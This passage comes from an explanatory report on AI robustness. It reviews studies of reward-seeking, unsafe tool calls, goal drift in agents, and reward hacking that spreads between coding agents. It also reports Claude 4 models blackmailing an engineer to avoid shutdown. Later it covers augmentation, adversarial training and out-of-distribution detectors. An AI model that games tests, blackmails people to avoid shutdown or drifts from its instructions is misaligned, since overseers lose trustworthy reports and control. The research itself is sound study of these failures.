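Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four evaluations a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the kind or amount of training.

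More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior because it separated the coin from the wall. It may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in every new training environment. It could even make reward-seeking worse. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as training grows more diverse, because thinking about the grader helps in every task, unlike narrower habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring these training pressures, which researchers can use to test such arguments.

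### Unfamiliar tools, long tasks and conflicting instructions

Developers have done much of their safety training in chat, where a model refuses a harmful request in words. An agent can also do harm by calling a tool, such as one that transfers money or changes a student's grade. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matching harmful requests with and without tools, and checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

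Command R 7B had the lowest figure because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Explicit safety reminders reduced failures from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Some of the gap between chat and tools may come from wording, because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts and still found that violations rose from 0% in chat to as much as 85% with tools.

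Refusals learned in plain text can carry over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on plain-text refusals appeared to reduce harmful tool calls in three cases, and the models kept at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. The same training did not work cleanly on every model.

Long tasks create a different risk: goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) and found that all the agents it tested drifted more under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while receiving messages that urged it to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models hardly drifted.

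This resistance often failed when a model took over from a weaker one. After GPT-4o-mini had drifted over 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. In a related test, several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable shares their predecessor had bought. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

Menon and colleagues also gave models one goal in the developer's standing instructions and a contradictory one in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the developer. Qwen3-235B followed the developer next most often, although it had readily inherited drift, so a model's obedience in a direct conflict was a poor guide to its behaviour in a long task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

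### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that follow a rule when alone also follow it among other agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing each design and prediction in advance, with 20,111 agents from six frontier models.

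Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code that merely satisfied particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Writing correct code and passing the tests normally go together, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun, but the faulty test made it impossible to do both.

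Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

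Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats:

| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

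Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The "accepted" label seems to work as permission, because identical code spread less without it. But even when a cheat is rejected, the record still shows agents how to do it, because it contains a working program that passes a test no correct program can pass.

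The habit of cheating could carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect seems to have come from the earlier conversation itself.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

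Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating also spread without a planted cheat in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 Gemini agents and 71 mathematical conjectures. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent found a flaw in the grader and its exploit spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and a quarter reported the cheating.

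### Values that did carry over

Safety training sometimes improves behavior in situations very different from those it covers. In simulated dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to the safety training examples, almost all of which were chats without tools. They tried several ways to fill this gap in Claude Sonnet 4's training, then tested the resulting models for blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

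Training on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma achieved as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the tests. The chats were quite unlike the tests, because the AI had no dilemma of its own and used no tools. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

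Training a model on scenarios similar to a test's can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, where it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

These results support the argument that reasons generalise better than rules. A list of rules cannot cover every case, but a model that has learned why a rule exists may be able to work out what to do in a new case. The counterargument is that values are vague and more detailed rules would leave less room for error. Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three sets of guidance with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons behind them, and the third instead added many detailed subrules,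 which made it about as long as the second.

Both additions reduced misalignment. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Li and colleagues also found that explanatory documents followed by example conversations cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. But with enough example conversations that included reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents.

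OpenAI has reported similar generalisation from reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Developers would also have to make the rewards consistent with the principles they teach.

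## Making the model itself more robust

Developers can train a model in ways that help it handle a wider range of situations. They cannot collect examples of situations that nobody has thought of, so every training method relies on an assumption about how new situations will differ from old ones. Where that assumption is wrong, the method may do nothing or even make the model worse.

### Altered copies of the training data

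Data augmentation is the method that needs the fewest resources. During training, a program alters each picture at random, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and keeps the original label. The network learns to give the same answer for every version. This should help if an unexpected change in the input resembles one of the alterations.

For years, researchers measured robustness with ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, to ordinary photographs at five strengths. To keep the test fair, they left those corruptions out of the altered pictures they trained on. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. Training on shifted, sheared and rotated copies made networks much better at recognising motion-blurred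 pictures, although the training included no motion blur. Several shifted copies of a picture were overlaid, which looks much like blur. Changing only the colours did not help.

To measure such resemblance, they defined the distance between a set of alterations A and a corruption c as

d(A, c) = min_{a ∈ A} ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

where f is the average change that an alteration or corruption makes to a network's internal values. The distance is small if even one alteration in the set resembles the corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6. Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network.

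| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (squares of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (mixtures of alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage on the dissimilar corruptions, while the broader methods kept more than half of theirs. Some of the gain from augmentation therefore extends to new corruptions, especially if the alterations are varied.

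Even a broad training method such as AugMix can make a network less accurate. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise traffic signs and tested it in artificial snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, a network trained only on clear pictures got 57.9% right, but one trained with AugMix got only 29.7%. The researchers had left out part of AugMix's original training formula, which may have made the method less effective.

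Training on images from a second network, which had learned to add realistic weather to clear pictures, worked better. It raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to between 59% and 70%. The best version used fairly mild rain and searched for the variants that were hardest for the network being trained. This approach requires examples of the bad weather in advance, and a network trained this way for rain may still fail in fog.

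### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst change that an attacker could make within a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a picture drawn from the data D, y for its correct label, and S for the set of allowed changes to the picture. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change δ that makes the answer most wrong. The outer part adjusts the network to make this worst-case loss small on average.

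A program calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. It trims any change that exceeds a limit and repeats both steps several times. A common limit is 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, which a person would hardly notice. The network then trains on the altered picture with the correct label.

If the worst-case loss is small for a picture, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. But the step-by-step search may miss the worst change, so finding only small losses doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee also covers only allowed changes, which alter each pixel by at most eight levels, and fog can alter a pixel by far more.

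Mądry and colleagues' model reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under their strongest attack. Later models did much better, but in *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 of them under conditions that differed from their training and found large losses in robustness. The best CIFAR-10 model withstood the attack it had trained on in 70.7% of cases. This fell to 44.4% when the same attack was combined with a shift in the pictures, and to 35.8% on average for six attacks it had not trained on. Models that did better under the familiar attack usually did better under these shifts too, but their robustness also fell further. Robustness to small pixel changes poorly predicted robustness to other attacks, such as recolouring or warping the image.

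*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes networks pretrained on large datasets and trains them further to resist attacks (adversarial training), in 1,440 set-ups. On two of six datasets, the best set-ups were more than 80% accurate under every type of change tested, including noise, blur and snow. Pretraining and adversarial training may therefore work well together, though the tests covered only changes that researchers already knew how to generate.

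The gains can disappear when the data come from a different source. In the traffic-sign experiment, adversarial training gave 54.0% accuracy in heavy rain, slightly less than ordinary training did. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that adversarial training helped detectors of faked faces only a little on another dataset, and sometimes made them more vulnerable.

### Training for the worst group

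Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a network can do well overall while failing on rare cases. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ L(θ, x, y) ],

where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. No mixture of the groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group has by itself. The method therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions, on the assumption that the surprise will be a new mixture of familiar groups. For the closed traffic lanes discussed earlier, one group could contain lanes with cones but no sign. The model that looks only for signs would do badly on this group, so training would focus on it.

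In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. An ordinary network was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group. Group DRO raised the worst-group figure to 76.9%, and stopping training early raised it to 86.0% but lowered average accuracy to 93.2%. Early stopping matters because a large network can memorise the whole training set, including the 56 rare pictures. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve.

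Developers have to know the relevant groups beforehand and label every training picture with its group. Even then, a small group may be unrepresentative, since 56 pictures cannot show every kind of waterbird on every kind of land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) found that existing methods failed when the pictures within a small group differed between training and testing. Its method lets each group's distribution shift by up to ε/√n during training, where n is the group's size and ε sets the overall caution. A group of 100 pictures can therefore shift ten times as far as a group of 10,000. This made the models more robust to new variants of known groups, but it does not prepare a model for a group that nobody listed.

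### Varied simulations and moved cameras

A simulator can produce situations that would be slow or dangerous to stage in the real world. In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary features such as lighting, surface textures and camera position while the model trains, hoping that the real world will then look to the model like one more variation. They have to choose the right features to vary, because a driving model trained in many kinds of sunlight but only on dry roads learns nothing about floods.

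Recent tests of robot arms show how uneven robustness can be. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. One model, π0, completed 94.2% of the standard simulated tasks. It completed 78.5% when the background changed, but only 15.8% when the camera moved and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

Newer models do better overall, but a moved camera remains a common weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2% on the standard tasks, 87.8% across all types of change, and 60.9% with a moved camera. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026), which had no extra training for these changes, scored 94.9% under new lighting and 65.7% with a moved camera. The gap is wider in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where one model scored 88.1% with noisy images and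 9.8% with a moved camera.

*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses an approach close to domain randomisation. It renders the same simulated moment from different viewpoints and trains the model to choose consistent actions across them. For a real robot, it trains with several cameras and tests with a camera position left out of the training data. This is a stricter test than using a position drawn at random from the training positions, but it still covers only a change of viewpoint.

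A model can also seem robust to a change because it ignores the input that changed. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instructions barely affected one model, but on one set of tasks that model did almost as well with no instructions at all. When Fei and colleagues asked models to pick up tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero because the models largely ignored the words and tended to carry out the original task.

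### Large and varied training sets

Another approach is to train on an enormous range of data, in the hope that it already includes what the designers failed to anticipate. Vision models now learn from huge collections of pictures gathered from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that one such collection, LAION, contains pictures resembling the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen blurry and snowy pictures before.

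*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) takes the opposite view, that standard training sets typically lack these corruptions. It found that extra data helped much more with artistic renderings than with ImageNet-C. But the evidence from LAION is more direct, because it includes matching pictures. A few examples may also be enough. In an experiment by Mintun and colleagues, errors on noisy pictures stayed low until almost none of the training alterations contained noise.

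Li, Klein and colleagues created six highly artificial distortions to test web-trained models on something new. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large network that recognised 99.8% of ordinary pictures recognised 88.2% with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% with mosaics and 24.6% with stickers. After training on the distortions themselves, it recognised 80.6% of mosaics and 67.4% of stickered pictures. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information for it to avoid many of its earlier mistakes.

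Even so, the best of the 58 models generally matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Varied training seems to produce skills that extend to unfamiliar distortions, but a developer could not have predicted from the 99.8% score that stickers would be so much harder than checkerboards.

### Adaptation during use

A system can also adjust after it meets the new conditions, so developers do not have to guess them in advance. One simple method recalculates the averages that a network uses to scale its internal values. If fog lowers the contrast of every picture, for example, the network can partly compensate. Mintun and colleagues adapted only these averages to various image alterations. How closely the alterations resembled the test corruption still predicted the error rate, so even this small adjustment depended on adapting to the right kind of picture.

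A robot can also learn from the results of its own movements. If it moves its arm left and the arm moves diagonally in the camera image, the camera has probably turned. *Reflective VLA* (2026) applies this idea to robot models and tests it by shifting the camera up to 75 degrees to either side and up to twice as far away as normal. The shift is hidden from the robot but stays fixed during each attempt at a task, so the robot can use earlier movements to correct later ones.

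Adaptation works only if the change lasts long enough for the model to adjust and its first mistakes are harmless. A robot arm can make a few trial movements in an empty space, but a car cannot safely find out how deep a flood is by driving into it. Adaptation that alters the network also changes its model scope, so earlier safety tests may no longer apply.

### Sensors that fail in different conditions

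Some surprises are easier to handle with better information than with better training. Cameras can read signs and distinguish colours, but they need light and a clear view. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and heavy rain much better than light does, but it produces a coarser picture. Combining these sensors helps if the surprise does not affect all of them equally.

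In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* claimed that the company's driving data had settled the debate in favour of using cameras, lidar and radar together. It also described detailed maps as a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't compare Waymo's cars with similar ones that lack lidar or radar.

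LIBERO-Plus provides a controlled comparison, though on a simulated robot with two cameras. One version of a model received pictures from an outside camera and one on the arm's wrist, while another received only the outside view.

| Change | Success with both cameras | Success with outside camera only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Outside camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| New lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% |
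| Noisy images | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 37.2% | 43.7% |

The wrist camera made a large difference when the outside camera moved, although it seemed almost unnecessary on the standard tasks. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with wrist cameras still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks. The wrist camera did not help when the arm started in a different pose, because that problem lies in planning the movement.

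A system can also compare what its sensors detect from one moment to the next. Pedestrians do not vanish, so a car should assume that one it detected a tenth of a second ago is still nearby. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently each time, it will miss them in three given consecutive frames only once in a thousand cases. But if it misses someone because it has never learned to recognise a winter coat, it may miss that person in every frame. Checking consistency over time therefore corrects brief lapses better than gaps in what the model has learned.

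### Slower driving and slower reasoning

In a degraded mode, a system keeps working but attempts less. A car in fog can slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it reliably detects obstacles. If its speed is v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration a, it needs

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car at 72 km/h needs 60 metres. At 36 km/h it needs only 20. If fog cuts reliable detection to 25 metres, the slower car can stop in time for an obstacle it has no name for, provided that it detects something there. The car must also recognise that its range has shrunk, and slowing down must itself be a safe response. Waymo's car in San Antonio slowed for the flooded road, but the water still washed it away.

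A car can also use a vision-language model to interpret strange scenes, since the model's general knowledge may cover events missing from the car's driving data. Waymo claims that such a model, trained with Google's Gemini, helps its cars handle situations far outside their standard training, such as a police officer directing traffic at a crash. It acknowledges that these models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. A faster system therefore drives the car, while the vision-language model supplies hints about what the scene means.

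If the slower system takes two seconds to answer, a car at 72 km/h travels 40 metres in that time. The faster system has to keep the car safe until the answer arrives, perhaps by slowing it down.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled cars that mishandled intersections where a person directs traffic, so problems remained in the kind of situation the company had used as an example. The public accounts of the recall do not establish whether the vision-language model misread the scene or whether it was right and its hints were ignored.

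### The boundary that training does not reveal

All these methods can enlarge the set of situations that a system handles, but none lets the system detect when it has left that set. Adversarial training comes closest, because its designers specify exactly which changes to an image they allow. But those limits are defined relative to known images, and a camera on the road has no original image to compare a new one with.

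The model's confidence does not reliably show when it is failing either. In the heaviest rain, the best network that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained on heavy artificial rain was right 62.8% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 20.6 percentage points. That gap was smaller than the more than 30 points found with ordinary training, but still too large for confidence to identify which signs the network had misread.

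Tests can estimate how often a model fails under a particular shift, but they can't identify which input it will get wrong next. If better training raises the share of situations a car handles correctly from 95% to 99%, the car makes a fifth as many mistakes, but it may act just as confidently when it makes them. Better training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to detect, because a network that learns to ignore fog may discard the signs of fog that a monitor needs.

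## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers add detectors that try to recognise unfamiliar inputs while a system runs. Most detectors compute a single number for each input and compare it with a threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends methods that work on a finished network without retraining it and do not harm its performance on familiar inputs. If s(x) is a score that should be high for familiar inputs, the detector

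accepts x if s(x) ≥ λ, and rejects it otherwise.

Developers usually set the threshold λ using familiar data, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of a held-out set of pictures. This fixes the false alarm rate in ordinary conditions, but not how many unfamiliar inputs will get through. Activation probes on language models also compare a score with a threshold, but their score measures a particular property, such as deception, rather than unfamiliarity.

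### Three common scores

The simplest score is the network's own highest confidence, called the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p_k(x).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that a classifier's confidence score can help detect unfamiliar inputs even though the percentages are misleading. A detector only needs familiar inputs to tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it was usually even more confident about real digits. When a digit and a noise image were paired at random, the digit had the higher score 90% of the time.

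Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead used the class scores f_1 to f_K before softmax turns them into percentages. In its simplest form, their score is the negative energy:

s(x) = log(e^{f_1(x)} + … + e^{f_K(x)}).

Suppose one picture gets class scores of 9, 4 and 3, and another gets 5, 0 and −1. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the highest confidence is 99.1% for both. Their negative energies are 9.01 and 5.01, so a threshold of 7 would separate them. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

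The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the internal values from which its last layer computes the class scores. It measures how far the features z of an input lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c:

s(x) = −min_c √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)].

The matrix Σ records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. A deviation therefore adds more to the distance if the feature usually varies little. With a single feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the nearest class average.

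The toy classifier that separates cars from pedestrians by width shows how these scores differ. Suppose car widths average 1.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m.

| Object | Highest confidence | Negative energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, 1.8 m | 96% | 3.2 | 0 |
| Narrow car, 1.7 m | 94% | 2.9 | 1 |
| Fallen tree, 4.0 m | 99.9994% | 12.0 | 22 |
| Sofa in the road, 1.8 m | 96% | 3.2 | 0 |

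The energy score has the same weakness as confidence here, because it also rises with the score for "car". The Mahalanobis distance easily identifies the tree as unfamiliar. None of the scores can identify the sofa as unfamiliar, because the classifier measures only width and the sofa is as wide as a car.

### Two measures of a detector

Researchers most often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half:

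AUROC = P(s(x_in) > s(x_out)) + ½ P(s(x_in) = s(x_out)).

A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50% (or 0.5), and a perfect one has an AUROC of 100%. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use a single threshold. A second measure, the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95), is therefore calculated at one threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

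A detector with a high AUROC can still accept every unfamiliar input at the threshold used. Suppose every unfamiliar input scores above the lowest 10% of familiar inputs and below the other 90%. The AUROC is then 90%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is lower than every unfamiliar input's score, so the detector accepts all the unfamiliar inputs and the FPR95 is 100%.

Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on a network that classifies small photographs, using six sets of unfamiliar pictures. The average FPR95 was 51% with the maximum softmax probability and 33% with the energy score. FPR95 doesn't measure whether the network's answers were right, so a detector can lower it by rejecting unfamiliar pictures that the network would have classified correctly.

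### Ensembles, density models and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. The networks should agree where the training data determined the answer and may disagree elsewhere. If H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the ensemble's total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement.

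Suppose two networks classify the same picture, and both give "car" and "pedestrian" 50% each. Both predictions show that the picture is ambiguous. If one network instead gives "car" 100% and the other gives "pedestrian" 100%, the average prediction is still 50% each, but all the uncertainty now comes from the difference between the networks. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge, and many use it to detect unfamiliar inputs.

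A density model estimates p(x), how densely the training data cluster around an input x, without using the labels. The detector then rejects inputs with a low estimated density, which seems to address unfamiliarity directly.

Conformal prediction turns almost any score into a rule with a statistical guarantee. To use it with a classifier, a developer sets aside n labelled examples and scores how badly the correct label fits each one, for instance as 1 minus the network's confidence in that label. For the output to include the correct label 95% of the time, the developer sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 examples, this is the 95th score. For a new input, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. A clear picture might yield {car}, and a doubtful one {car, pedestrian}.

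The set contains the correct label with at least 95% probability, however poor the network is, because a poor network produces larger sets. The proof assumes that the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every order of the examples is equally likely. If so, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. But if all the old pictures show clear days and the new one shows fog, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all inputs, so the set may contain the correct label much less often for a rare kind of picture.

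Developers can also use the method to detect unfamiliar inputs, by rejecting an input only if it looks stranger than nearly all the examples they set aside. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5%, on inputs that are exchangeable with those examples. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs.

### An uncertain label is not an unfamiliar input

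Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot fix detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence or features. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart. Low confidence means that the classifier has trouble choosing among those classes, and a large distance in feature space means that the features are unusual. Neither establishes whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what detection requires.

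A network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, and was then shown dogs. It had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A network with only three classes may learn unusually few features, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, using the networks' features and the correct labels. The classifier still made errors on difficult datasets, even though it had labels that ordinary detectors lack. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short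 of perfect on one dataset. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as an error that no feature-based method can remove, but it is an estimate, because their classifier could draw only straight boundaries and a more flexible one might do better.

Even when features contain the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar input, a detector may give it too little weight. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding these combinations required the unfamiliar pictures themselves, and a selection that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others.

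Detection scores based on confidence both flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network reasonably has low confidence in any one label. These familiar photographs were hard to tell from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also had high confidence on pictures of striped patterns, a class they had never learned, and detection of these pictures was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, four detection scores computed from the networks' class scores, including confidence and energy, each had an average FPR95 above 60%.

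The same problem appeared in language. BART had learned from text in many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At 95% acceptance, the detectors accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Accepting the caption pairs may be harmless, because they pose the same task and the model may answer many correctly. But the result shows that the model's confidence barely changed with the source.

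### More data and added outliers

The argument also applies to ensembles, because disagreement between their networks also measures uncertainty about labels. Unlimited data from the familiar classes would remove that uncertainty, but unfamiliar objects would still exist. Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a mathematical approximation of the uncertainty in its last layer. As training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model. They did not test an ensemble of separate networks, so for ensembles the conclusion rests on the theoretical argument.

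Another remedy shows the network some unfamiliar pictures during training. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give correct labels to familiar pictures and equal confidence in every class to the outliers:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)].

Here ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target, y is the correct label, x′ is an outlier, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets how much the outliers count. Liu and colleagues instead used outliers to train the network to keep a gap between the energies of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. This cut the average FPR95 in their test from 33% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

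Such results depend on which outliers are used in training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that a perfect solution to the energy-based training problem is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. A detector trained this way may therefore learn little about other kinds of unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues trained a network with varied photographs as outliers, it became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not handwritten digits.

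It also became worse at its main task, with accuracy falling by more than 10% on familiar classes that looked different because of noise or a different source of photographs. Training it to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures had made it less able to handle harmless changes. This makes the training a poor choice for a car that needs to recognise pedestrians in fog.

An extra class called "something else" has a similar limit. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

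### Why a density is not enough

Density models avoid the reliance on labels, but p(x) describes only the familiar data. The probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, Bayes' rule gives

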